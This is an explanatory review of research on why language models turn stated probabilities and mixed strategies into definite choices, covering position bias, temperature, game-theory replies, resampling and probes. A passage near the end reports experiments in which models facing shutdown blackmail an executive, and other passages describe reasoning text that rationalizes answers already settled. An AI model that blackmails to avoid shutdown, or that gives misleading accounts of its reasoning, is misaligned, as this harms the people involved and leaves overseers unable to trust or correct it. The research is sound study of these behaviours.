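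With more than two equally likely options, the irrelevant features can make a model's choices very uneven. In the server-patrol task, Gu and colleagues told the models to select each of four servers with equal probability, and made 1,024 independent calls to each model. Gemini 3 Flash chose its least-inspected server in about 3 percent of calls, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose theirs in about 0.1 percent. An attacker who knew which server each model inspected least would succeed against the last two about 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if they had chosen the servers with equal probability.

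The order of the list mattered here too. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model chose "up" most often. When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it chose "left" and "right", now third and fourth, most often, so a bias toward the word "up" cannot explain the results.

### Is reasoning to blame?

Gemma 4's immediate answers are the most direct evidence that a model can produce the step without writing any reasoning. Gu and colleagues report a similar result for the smaller Qwen3-8B, which, with its thinking mode off, replied 42 every time they asked for a number drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Turning thinking on made its numbers vary, but they were still far from uniform. Gemini models with their thinking budget set to zero also failed. Gu and colleagues could not run this test on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.0 Pro because their thinking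 mode cannot be turned off.

Position bias also occurs without reasoning. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by producing a single token, without reasoning first. In some prompts, options A and B were the same portfolio. On an index where 1 means a model treats the two labels alike, nine of the twelve scored below 0.1. GPT-4o scored 0.009, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 scored 0.000. Most of the open-weight models favoured the first option. The bias seems to matter mainly when the options are nearly equal, since all twelve models reliably rejected a portfolio that was worse on both risk and return. The models were choosing by preference, not following a stated probability, but the results show that a model answering immediately can be nearly certain to pick a particular label even when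 the options are identical.

Training is a plausible common cause. Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer teaches models to avoid random output, though they did not test this. Gu and colleagues' OLMo3 results fit this idea, since the reasoning version strongly preferred the digit 3 and its base model did not. The two models have different weights, but both ran with reasoning off, so the comparison is evidence about the later stages of training and provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning text. Training can also reduce such preferences. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with an objective that penalised unequal treatment of identical options, its score on their index rose from 0.836 to about 0.99.

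Only a few comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning, because the model's weights have to stay the same. Foster's tests of three open-weight models meet this condition, as do Gu and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 and Gemini models with thinking on and off. Comparisons between Foster's open-weight and commercial models, or among the eight models in *Failure to Mix*, involve different weights. According to Gu and colleagues, a parallel study by Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), *Large Language Models are Bad Dice Players*, included reasoning models but did not examine the effect of the chain of thought.

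Even when the weights stayed the same, turning reasoning on or off also changed the prompt. With reasoning off, Foster's prompt told the model to reply with only a letter. With reasoning on, it told the model to think step by step and end with a sentence announcing its choice. For Qwen3.8, the software also added a system message that set the reasoning effort to a very high level. Gu and colleagues added an instruction to output the value directly when they turned thinking off. An instruction to "think through your decision" may itself suggest that there is a right answer to find, and these experiments cannot separate that effect from the effect of the text the model then writes.

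Qwen3.8 moved from a rough mixture in immediate answers to a perfect step with reasoning, which is still strong evidence that the reasoning condition as a whole can remove variation. But this is one model out of three, and the step is too common in immediate answers for reasoning to be its only cause.

### Temperature

Foster varied the temperature only with reasoning off. He kept a setting if at least 95 percent of the replies in a first batch were valid, and stopped raising the temperature once a setting failed. In the stated-probability task, the highest temperatures he kept were 1 for Nemotron, 1.25 for Qwen3.8 and 1.5 for Gemma 4.

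Qwen3.8 responded to temperature as expected for a model that gives the two letters fairly similar scores. Its mean error fell from 17.6 points at temperature 0.25 to 9.1 at temperature 1, then rose slightly to 9.5 at 1.25. Over the same range, its share of less likely choices rose from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, passing the correct share of 17.3 percent. A temperature between 1 and 1.25 would presumably give the right number of less likely choices overall, but not the right number at each target. At every temperature Foster tested, each open-weight model's frequencies differed significantly from at least five of the nine stated probabilities.

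Turning reasoning on at temperature 1 changed Qwen3.8's choice frequencies slightly more than lowering the temperature of its immediate answers from 1 to 0.25 did. At 0.25, the choice frequencies of its immediate answers were almost a step function of the probabilities it was given.

At the unequal targets, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter in 23,040 immediate answers over six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. Of these answers, 960 were at temperature 1.5 with targets of one third and two thirds. Since none of them was the less likely letter, its average probability there was very probably below 0.3 percent. If the prompt variants were alike, the two letters' scores differed by more than 8, whereas a one-to-two mixture at that temperature requires a difference of about 1. Getting one-to-two odds from a gap that wide would take a temperature above 12, but a fifth of Gemma 4's replies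 were already invalid at temperature 2.

Nemotron's error fell from 36.7 to 29.8 points as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1, but its share of less likely choices stayed near 37 percent. Its main problem was a bias toward the named letter, and raising the temperature did not shift that bias to another letter.

With reasoning on, Foster ran the models at temperature 1 and, as a small check on presentation effects, at temperature 0 with one reply per prompt variant, so his results do not show how a higher temperature would affect choices made after reasoning. Yang and Zhang raised Gemini 2.5 Pro, which always reasons, from its default temperature of 1 to the maximum of 2, and the step did not noticeably change. Gu and colleagues also varied Qwen3's temperature with thinking on, but their task gave every option the same probability, so there was no likelier option for the model to favor.

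## Which arguments turn a mixture into a definite choice?

With reasoning on, thousands of differently worded texts ended in the same letter, so they may share arguments. Foster searched and read the reasoning from a second task, a game in which the models have to derive the probabilities themselves. In many replies, the model works out the correct mixture and then gives a reason for choosing one action outright. The text alone cannot show whether that reason causes the choice or only accompanies it.

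### A game in which both actions pay the same

The game is matching pennies with unequal prizes. Row chooses Top or Bottom while Column chooses Left or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. Each cell lists Row's prize, then Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The base prize u was a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. The multiplier affects only the prize Row gets when Row plays Top and Column plays Left.

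If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns (2 − p)u on average from Left and (1 + p)u from Right, which are equal only when p = ½. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns (1 + (k − 1)q)u on average from Top and (2 − q)u from Bottom, which are equal only when q = 1/k. At these probabilities, neither player can gain by changing strategy. This is called a Nash equilibrium. When k is 4, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a quarter of the time.

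Each player's probabilities make the other player's two actions equally good, so a bigger prize for Row changes Column's probabilities and leaves Row's at one half. If Row played Top more than half the time, Column would earn more by always playing Right.

In equilibrium, Column earns an average of 1.5u whether it plays Left or Right. Because the payoffs are tied, a model that has worked this out can always argue for either action by appealing to some other consideration. No such argument is decisive, since neither action earns more as long as the opponent keeps to the equilibrium.

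With reasoning on, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies when Row's prize was largest (k = 8), close to the 96 percent that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found among human players in 2001. The models had learned about mixed strategies. At the $100 base prize, the phrase "mixed strategy" appears in over 90 percent of the reasoning texts from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Nemotron and Gemini. However, the prompt described a single game and did not ask for a random choice, so a definite choice breaks no instruction here, whereas it does when the prompt states the probabilities.

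### The replies that Foster read

Foster read 68 replies in full, all from games with k at 4 or 8 and a base prize of $100.

| Model and role | Choice | Replies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, Row | Top | 6 | Smaller possible regret; five also treated Left and Right as equally likely |
| Gemma 4, Row | Top | 6 | Three judged Left likely enough for Top to pay; three cited Top's equal minimum and higher maximum prize |
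| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Row | Top | 8 | Left is likely enough for Top to pay |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Row | Bottom | 2 | Column will expect Top and play Right |
| Qwen3.8, Column | Right | 6 | Larger equilibrium probability; five also expected Row to go for the large prize |
| Gemma 4, Column | Right | 5 | Row will go for the large prize; larger equilibrium probability |
| Gemma 4, Column | Left | 5 | Higher joint earnings |
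| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Column | Right | 10 | Row will go for the large prize; five also cited the larger equilibrium probability |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Column | Right | 10 | Larger equilibrium probability |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Column | Left | 10 | Higher joint earnings |

All 28 replies from Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 computed the equilibrium correctly, as did 17 of Haiku's 20. Of Haiku's other three replies, two gave Column's probability of Left as one half and one did not finish the calculation.

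The sample shows which arguments occur but not how common each one is, because Foster deliberately drew equal numbers of Left and Right replies for Gemma 4 and Haiku as Column. In the full data, both models chose Left in only 15 to 19 percent of replies at these values of k. Foster also devised the categories after looking at the replies, and the sample includes no replies from Nemotron or GPT-6 Luna.

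### Taking the larger probability as advice

Of the 31 Column replies that chose Right, 26 cited its larger equilibrium probability (75 percent at k = 4) as a reason to play it. Row's prizes determine that probability, which makes Row's two actions equally good. It does not mean that Right earns Column more. If Column always followed this argument, Row would always choose Bottom, and Column would earn u instead of 1.5u.

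The same jump from "more often" to "always" would also produce the near-total preference for the likelier option in the stated-probability task.

### Breaking the tie

All 15 Column replies that chose Left cited joint earnings. The two prizes add up to (k + 1)u when Row plays Top and Column plays Left, and to 3u in the other three cells. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, these totals are $500 and $300, so Left offers a chance of the larger total. This is a reasonable way to settle one tie, although nothing in the prompt makes joint earnings a goal. If Column used the same tie-breaker in every game, Row could always play Top, and Column would again earn only u.

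Gemma 4's five Left replies reached the tie differently, from the assumption that Row would respond perfectly to whatever Column chose. Column would then earn $100 from either action. This comparison leaves out mixtures, such as playing Left and Right with equal probability, which would earn Column an average of $150 whatever Row did.

When k is 2, the prizes in every cell add up to 3u, so even joint earnings give no reason to prefer one action over another. The models then took the action that came first in the prompt. As Row, Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies and Qwen3.8 in 1,432. Qwen3.8 was this consistent even though its reasoning contained the word "arbitrary" or "arbitrarily" in 98.5 percent of its Row replies at the $100 base prize.

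Rock-paper-scissors also has no likelier action, since its equilibrium gives each action a probability of one third. Guo, Lv and colleagues report in *The Illusion of Randomness* that models state these probabilities correctly but systematically deviate from them in play. Treating the more probable action as the recommended one therefore cannot be the only reason models choose unevenly when they know the correct mixture.

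### Predicting the opponent

Most of Row's arguments start from Row's large prize. At k = 4 and a base prize of $100, Top pays $400 or $100, while Bottom pays $100 or $200. If Left and Right are equally likely, Top earns $250 on average and Bottom earns $150. Top also has a lower maximum regret, because Row can miss out on at most $100 by choosing Top but as much as $300 by choosing Bottom. These calculations are correct, but they treat Column's choice as a coin flip even though Column can also see the $400 prize.

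In eleven Row replies, three from Gemma 4 and eight from Gemini, the model instead compared the probability of Left with the break-even value of 1/k. At k = 4, Top earns more if Column plays Left with a probability above 25 percent, and Bottom earns more if the probability is below that. An estimate of 26 percent therefore leads to Top just as definitely as an estimate of 90 percent. Even if the estimate changes gradually, the best response switches abruptly at 25 percent, which is exactly the true probability of Left in equilibrium.

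Twenty Column replies predicted that Row would be drawn to the large prize and chose Right as the best response. This is the strongest argument for Column because it gives a reason to expect higher earnings. The prediction is also largely accurate. The human players and most of the models chose Top nearly every time when the prize was largest, and always choosing Right against them would earn Column almost 2u.

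This reasoning fails against an opponent who takes it one step further. Gemini's replies contradict each other in this way. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top the better choice, but as Column it never chose Left in 720 replies at k = 4 and k = 8. Foster compares this to the level-k account of human players, in which a level-1 player responds to an opponent who chooses at random and a level-2 player responds to a level-1 opponent. Gemini's Row replies fit level 1 and its Column replies fit level 2. Gemini may also have been recalling the human results, because Goeree or Holt appears in the reasoning summaries for 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4.

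Yang and Zhang print a complete reply of this kind from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prompt tells the model that it runs a startup and that a dominant company wants to drive it out of business. Each company chooses a luxury or an affordable product. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if both choose the same.

If the rival wants to minimise the startup's earnings, the startup should choose luxury with probability 60 percent, which earns it $6 million on average whichever product the rival chooses. Gemini 2.5 Pro never derived this mixture. It reasoned that the $15 million would tempt the startup towards the affordable product, that the rival would foresee this and also choose affordable, and that the startup should therefore choose luxury. But the rival could foresee that too and switch to luxury, leaving the startup with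 nothing. Each further step reverses the answer, so the choice depends on where the reasoning stops. The reply gives no reason to stop at the third step.

A single reply cannot show how often this happens. But Yang and Zhang report that models were much less likely to consider the game-theoretic solution in the business problem than in matching pennies, and that the models' choice frequencies became erratic. So in the business problem, a model may go wrong before it has any mixture to carry out.

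### "But since I have to pick one"

In one reply as Row, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. The reply does have to end in one action, but a coin flip also picks one action, so having to give a single answer doesn't require a reason why that answer is better.

The prompts may encourage this step. Foster's prompt requires a closing sentence of the form "Therefore, I choose X", which reads like the conclusion of an argument, and several of Yang and Zhang's prompts state that the model "MUST pick" an option. Neither experiment varied this wording, so its influence is unknown.

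Some replies include a statement that the model cannot produce a random outcome. Foster searched for such statements in the stated-probability task and found them in 88 percent of Nemotron's replies, 68 percent of Qwen3.8's, 45 percent of Haiku's, 5 percent of Gemma 4's, 2 percent of Luna's and none of Gemini's. For the commercial models, he could search only the provider's summary of the reasoning and the visible reply.

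The statement is partly right, since nothing passes the stated probability to the sampler, but sampling can still make a model's answers vary. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports that Phi-4 sometimes added a note that it could not generate random numbers and sometimes one that its number was random. The belief also cannot be necessary for the step in Foster's data, because Gemma 4 and Gemini hardly ever expressed it, yet neither ever chose the less likely letter at the unequal targets.

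### Imagined draws

A model's reasoning can also describe an imagined random draw and follow its result. If the imagined results had the right frequencies and the model followed them, its choices would match the stated probabilities. The keyword search found the outcome of an imagined draw in 64.5 percent of Gemma 4's stated-probability replies and 82.2 percent of Nemotron's. But in 3,840 replies each at the unequal targets, Gemma 4 never chose the less likely letter and Nemotron chose it 46 times, when about 666 such choices were expected.

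The percentages include replies at the one-half target. Even if every reply at that target contained an imagined draw, at least 60 percent of Gemma 4's replies at the unequal targets and 80 percent of Nemotron's also contained one. If the draws at the unequal targets were fair and spread evenly over those targets, and the models' choices matched them, they alone would have produced about 400 choices of the less likely letter from Gemma 4 and 530 from Nemotron.

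The search counts mentions of a random draw, whether or not the draw determined the choice. It matches phrases such as "lands on" and "the random number is" followed by a digit, so it also counts a sentence that only explains what would happen if a coin landed on heads. In some of the other texts, the imagined draw may always come out on the likelier side, or the model may imagine an unlikely result and then set it aside. The counts cannot distinguish these possibilities.

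Coronado-Blázquez describes such draws in a small, 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He prompted it and five other models for random numbers from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. In about 60 percent of its reasoning texts, DeepSeek-R1 used imagined dice, coins, spinners or numbers in a hat. In a similar share it wrote a short program, and in many of these cases it claimed to have run the program, though it had no means of doing so. It also used the current time, which it had no access to. In one case it took 23 seconds past the minute and divided by 5 to get a remainder of 3.

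Even DeepSeek-R1's careful procedures could be biased. In one text, the model made up seven coin flips, read them as a binary number from 0 to 127, added 1 to results up to 99, and subtracted 28 from the rest. With real coins, this would make each number from 72 to 99 twice as likely as any other. In about 60 percent of the texts, the model decided it was overcomplicating the task and picked a number by instinct, often a familiar one such as 42 or 73. It could propose up to 40 numbers in a single text, and its final answer often differed from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. The reasoning did not make the numbers uniform, and the model still avoided the extremes of each range.

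A preference for middling numbers could make a model that imagines random draws consistently choose the likelier letter in Foster's task. Suppose the model imagines a number from 1 to 100 and chooses the named letter if the number is no higher than the stated percentage. Any number from 34 to 66 then selects the likelier letter at all eight unequal targets, because none of those targets lies between 33⅓ and 66⅔ percent. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it cannot explain every case. When the stated probability of "1" is 45 percent, an imagined 42 would give the answer "1", but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer in only 2 of 100 calls.

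### When the likelier option is the right answer

Choosing the likelier option is correct in a common and very similar task. Suppose a machine draws A with probability 70 percent and B with 30 percent, and a player scores a point for a correct guess. Always guessing A scores 0.70 on average. Guessing A 70 percent of the time and B the rest scores 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.58. Mixing guesses scores lower because the player sometimes picks B, which is right only 30 percent of the time.

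When a prompt asks for A with probability 70 percent, only the choice frequency matters, because there is no hidden result to guess. Always choosing A misses the target by 30 percentage points, while choosing A 70 percent of the time meets it exactly, even though that strategy scored only 0.58 as a guess. Arguing for A because it is "more likely to be right" applies a scoring rule meant for guessing.

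The genetics problem is harder because it involves both tasks. Each ambiguous read came from either gene A or gene B, so the likelier gene is the better guess for any one read. But Yang and Zhang asked for final counts that reflect the genes' true activity. Suppose that of 500 ambiguous reads, 200 came from A and 300 from B. Always choosing B assigns 300 reads correctly but moves all 200 of A's reads to B. Choosing A with probability 40 percent assigns only about 260 correctly, but the errors cancel in the final counts because about 120 of each gene's reads go to the other.

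The models derived the 40 percent policy in all 100 runs but chose gene A in almost none of them. The prompt also required the model to pick A or B for "this independent task", which directs attention to the single read. A model would produce this result if it switched at the end from preserving the totals to guessing the source of one read, but the choice frequencies alone cannot confirm that this happened.

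### Proposed causes

Yang and Zhang suggest that reinforcement learning on questions with one correct answer causes the step from a mixture to a definite choice, and the scoring calculation shows how it could. If training rewards each answer that matches a key, a model that is 70 percent confident in A gets more reward by always answering A than by varying its answer, so training would strengthen arguments for the more likely option. This is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model with and without such rewards and comparing how closely the copies follow stated probabilities.

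A broader conjecture is that post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on text, sharpens its distributions in general. The OLMo3 comparison by Gu and colleagues fits this, but it cannot show which stage is responsible, or that sharpening leads a model to argue for a definite choice instead of keeping the mixture.

Only the third proposal comes with experiments on a model's internal workings. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) mainly studied the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Three larger models cooperated in every round when they answered immediately. One of them, Llama-3-70B, defected in nearly every round when it reasoned step by step.

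They then examined the smaller Llama-3-8B by converting the activity of its intermediate layers into provisional answers. The answers from most layers leaned towards defecting, but those from the late layers were 95 percent for cooperating, and the final layer reduced this to 39 percent. They could move the probability of cooperating from 0 to 92.5 percent by fixing one component of the activity at layer 22. This is good causal evidence, but the effect depends on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". When they renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the larger models' cooperation fell from 100 percent to between 36 and 52 percent.

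Their result also complicates the sharpening conjecture. In earlier measurements, the base version of Llama-3-8B ended firmly on cooperating, without the final correction, so further training made this choice less one-sided.

The mechanism does not explain why models fail to mix. The equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect every time, which requires no randomness. In a related intervention on ordinary matching pennies, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos raised or lowered the same component at layers 20, 22 and 24, but this did not reliably control the choice. They also tested twelve randomly generated games whose only equilibrium was a mixture. No model came near the equilibrium in any of them, even though the actions were named "Circle" and "Square" and the words that trigger the cooperative effect were absent.

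## When during the reasoning is the choice settled?

A complete reply does not show whether the model's choice was still open when its argument began. To find out, researchers use resampling, in which they have the model continue many times from an earlier point in the text.

### Resampling a partial text

The experimenter takes one reasoning path and deletes everything after some point. The model then generates perhaps 200 new continuations from the remaining text, each ending in an answer. The share that end in A estimates the conditional choice probability of A given that text. The experimenter moves the cut to the next sentence, repeats the procedure, and plots the estimates along the path.

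Suppose a prompt asks for A with probability 30 percent. With invented numbers, one path might give these results.

| Last sentence kept | Continuations ending in A, out of 200 | Estimated probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| None (the prompt alone) | 40 | 20% |
| "I should choose A with probability 30 percent." | 42 | 21% |
| "I will imagine a number from 1 to 100." | 66 | 33% |
| "The number is 22." | 198 | 99% |

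On this path the choice was open until the model wrote the number. Stating the intended probability changed almost nothing.

The probability at any cut is the average of the probabilities after each possible next sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. If the model has a 33 percent chance of A before it writes the number, then about a third of the continuations must go on to favour A. Rises on some paths therefore balance falls on others. If pₜ is the probability of A after t sentences and p(r) its value at the end of the path, the variance between paths is the sum of the expected squared moves:

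Var[p(r)] = Σₜ E[(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)²]

Each stretch of reasoning thus accounts for a specific share of the variation. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) estimated these shares for AI agents in situations where their actions varied between runs. On one set of tasks, the first 30 percent of the reasoning accounted for 36 percent of the variance in the outcome, and the first 70 percent accounted for 62 percent.

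Cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately takes less compute than resampling, but can give a very different result. If the reasoning is cut after "I will imagine a number from 1 to 100", the model might always answer B, the more likely option, even though a third of its continuations would have ended in A. Resampling would show those A answers because it lets the model finish reasoning before it answers.

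### Forking tokens

The best-known early version of the method is Forking Paths Analysis. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They first generated a base path by taking the most probable token at every step. At each position, they also tried the other tokens with substantial probability and sampled a batch of completions after each. They then weighted the final answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, which gave an outcome distribution for every position in the text.

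In one example, a question about an actress, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until token 34, where the distribution suddenly collapsed to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Taking the top-scoring token at each step had led the model into a branch that most of its sampled completions would not have followed. Bigelow and colleagues call such a position a forking token. They found forking tokens in many texts, some at content words such as a year and others at punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

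With few samples, chance can produce similar jumps. If the true probability is 50 percent, an estimate from 20 continuations has a standard error of 11 percentage points, and one from 200 has a standard error of 3.5. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the movement is real in *Forking Fast*. They studied two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 100 multiple-choice questions, and generated 1.77 billion tokens.

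With 200 samples per position (1,000 for two questions), the curves became smooth except for sharp changes at a few forks. The remaining jitter shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise would. In these two models, most tokens had little effect on the answer, and a few had a large effect. The GPT-3.5 study had already described a similar pattern of long stable stretches separated by sharp changes.

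*Forking Fast* also reduces the number of samples the analysis needs, by detecting the forks statistically and pooling neighbouring positions between them. With 30 samples per position at every fourth token, this was about as accurate as using 3.3 times as many samples without pooling. At the largest forks, however, pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw counts, so finding exactly which sentence settled a choice still requires many samples around that sentence.

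### Which sentences move a hiring decision

Both forking studies mostly used questions with a correct answer. A hiring decision is closer to a free choice, since different runs can reasonably disagree. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the model Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decide whether to offer an interview. The résumé stayed the same except for the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They kept the eight prompts on which the answers varied most usefully. On average, 46.3 percent of the answers to these prompts were yes.

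For each résumé and name, Macar and colleagues generated 500 reasoning texts and sampled only one continuation from every sentence. Because a single yes or no gives almost no information about a particular sentence, they sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters of similar meaning and averaged within each cluster. A cluster's effect is the average change in the probability of a yes from just before one of its sentences to just after it.

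Some clusters raised the chance of an interview and others lowered it, and each cluster's effect was similar across texts. Among the most common clusters that strongly lowered it were remarks that the candidate was overqualified, for instance that an earlier job was more senior. Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often lowered it too. Of the texts containing a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no", 99 percent ended in no, but the sentence itself had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already settled the choice. Counting which phrases accompany which choices, as a keyword search does, would have made that sentence look decisive.

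The candidate's name changed how often the model wrote certain sentences. Between Black female and White male candidates, the difference in how often a sentence cluster appeared correlated weakly with the cluster's effect on the decision (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the appearance of particular sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect. That figure is less reliable than the resampling results, because such a regression can also attribute influence to sentences that only state a decision already made. Still, the experiment shows how a detail in the prompt can change how often the model makes a choice by making some arguments more common than others.

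Macar and colleagues selected both the model and the prompts for their variability, so these results describe how a varying choice develops but not how often choices vary.

### How a hint takes effect

In the same work, Macar and colleagues traced how an irrelevant hint enters the reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions, with or without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each version of each question 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

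They then moved the text to the version of the question without the hint. They kept only the first sentence and generated 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. Since the hint was gone, any remaining preference for the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted text.

The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted text grew longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The bias was spread over many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 percent less often when the model had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning.

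A listing-order effect could work the same way, with sentence after sentence slightly favoring the first option. To test this, an experimenter could transplant reasoning written with J listed first, piece by piece, into the prompt with J listed second, and measure how much of the preference for J remains.

### Whether the stated reason causes the choice

Gemma 4 wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top, but it might have chosen differently without that sentence. Deleting the sentence once is not enough to find out, because the model may write the same thing two sentences later. Macar and colleagues dealt with this problem by resampling until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the text. They used 20 reasoning texts from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, from a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant faces shutdown and can blackmail the executive responsible.

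Statements of self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts. Although these statements look like reasons for the blackmail and come before it, their absence hardly changed what the models did. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

The replacement text also matters in such tests. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten objections or sentences from other texts, blackmail rates barely moved. When they instead resampled until the model produced a similar objection itself, the effects were far larger, and for some objections blackmail stopped entirely. An edit may have little effect because it does not fit the model's own text, so a failed edit is weak evidence that the reasoning has no influence.

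### Evidence that the answer comes first

Other researchers argue that models often settle on an answer before they reason, and that the reasoning text then justifies that answer. Their main tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a model's final answer from the network's internal activity. A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

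In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of five small models from their activity just before the first word of reasoning. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on three tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along the direction the probe had found, which often flipped the answer. In one case, the model supported its new answer with the false claim that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. When they repeated the test on a reasoning model, few answers flipped.

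Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar result for reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a probe could predict the decision before the first reasoning token. Steering the models' internal activity changed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning text often rationalized the new decision.

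In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether four reasoning models would comply with or refuse a request. A probe at the first reasoning token predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt, cut each at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and generated eight final responses from each point.

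The measure of disagreement among the eight responses would average 0.875 if each response were a fair coin flip. At the 20 percent cut it was already below 0.2, which would mean a split of about 94 to 6 if every partial text were alike. Between 71 and 92 percent of the text's swings between refusing and complying had no significant effect on the response, and about three quarters of all swings occurred when the outcome was already nearly certain. The swings that did have a significant effect almost always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

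*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) offers preliminary evidence from one 8-billion-parameter model and a single question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model wrongly recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. Jo had a second model interpret the first model's activity during 22 replies, before the recommendation appeared. Its output was "walk" for 15, including five of the six that ended in "drive". The result depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the second model, and the sample is too small to support a general conclusion.

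### Commitment partway through

Several 2026 studies place the turning point later. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning texts after each sentence and forced an immediate answer. In one model's mathematics texts, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. One sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. The jump came after 13 to 23 percent of the text in a Gemma model and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the result, but they had almost no effect on the answer.

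Scalena and colleagues discarded texts in which the model was already correct without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removes many cases of early commitment, so their figures don't measure how common it is. Question difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that two large models settled on an answer very early when questions mainly required recall, but developed their answers as they reasoned through hard science questions. Stopping the model once a probe indicated that it was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the recall questions and 30 percent on the science questions, at similar accuracy.

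*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the point at which a correct answer became detectable inside the network with the point at which it appeared in the text. Across nine models, the two agreed on only 61.9 percent of reasoning steps. In most of the mismatches, the internal answer had already settled while the text still showed deliberation. By contrast, *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model trained to reason about whether to intervene, whose decision a probe could barely predict from its internal activity during most of the reasoning. The probe's score reached 0.976 at the end. With reasoning off, the decision was readable from the start.

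### What a probe before the reasoning can predict

Before the model samples its first token, the probes cannot distinguish runs that will end in A from runs that will end in B, because the network's activity is the same in every run of a given prompt, apart from rounding differences. If the model chooses A in 30 runs and B in 70, that activity can at most contain a leaning toward one option, or the proportion itself.

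Cox and colleagues tested their probes across different questions, and Ri and colleagues tested theirs across different requests with one reasoning text each. High scores show that the model's internal activity predicts which prompts lead to a yes or a refusal, but repeated runs of the same prompt could still disagree.

The low disagreement that Ri and colleagues measured after the 20 percent cut is also compatible with wide variation between reasoning paths. Suppose four of the eight reasoning texts for a prompt always lead to refusal and the other four always lead to compliance. The eight responses from each partial text then agree, so the measured disagreement is zero, although the model refuses half the time. In this case, the first fifth of the text settles the choice, and sampling determines which opening the model writes.

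### What each account predicts for a random choice

If the reasoning settles the choice, a model that chooses A in 30 percent of runs starts every run with a 30 percent probability of ending at A. As the reasoning proceeds, the probability curves for individual runs separate, until about 30 percent of them are near certainty for A and the rest near certainty for B. The separation would be abrupt if single steps decide the choice and gradual if many small influences add up. If the prompt settles the choice, the curves either all start near 0 percent or all start near 100 percent, and they stay there even when the wording of the reasoning differs. Repeated runs of the same prompt then cannot produce a mixture of A and B.

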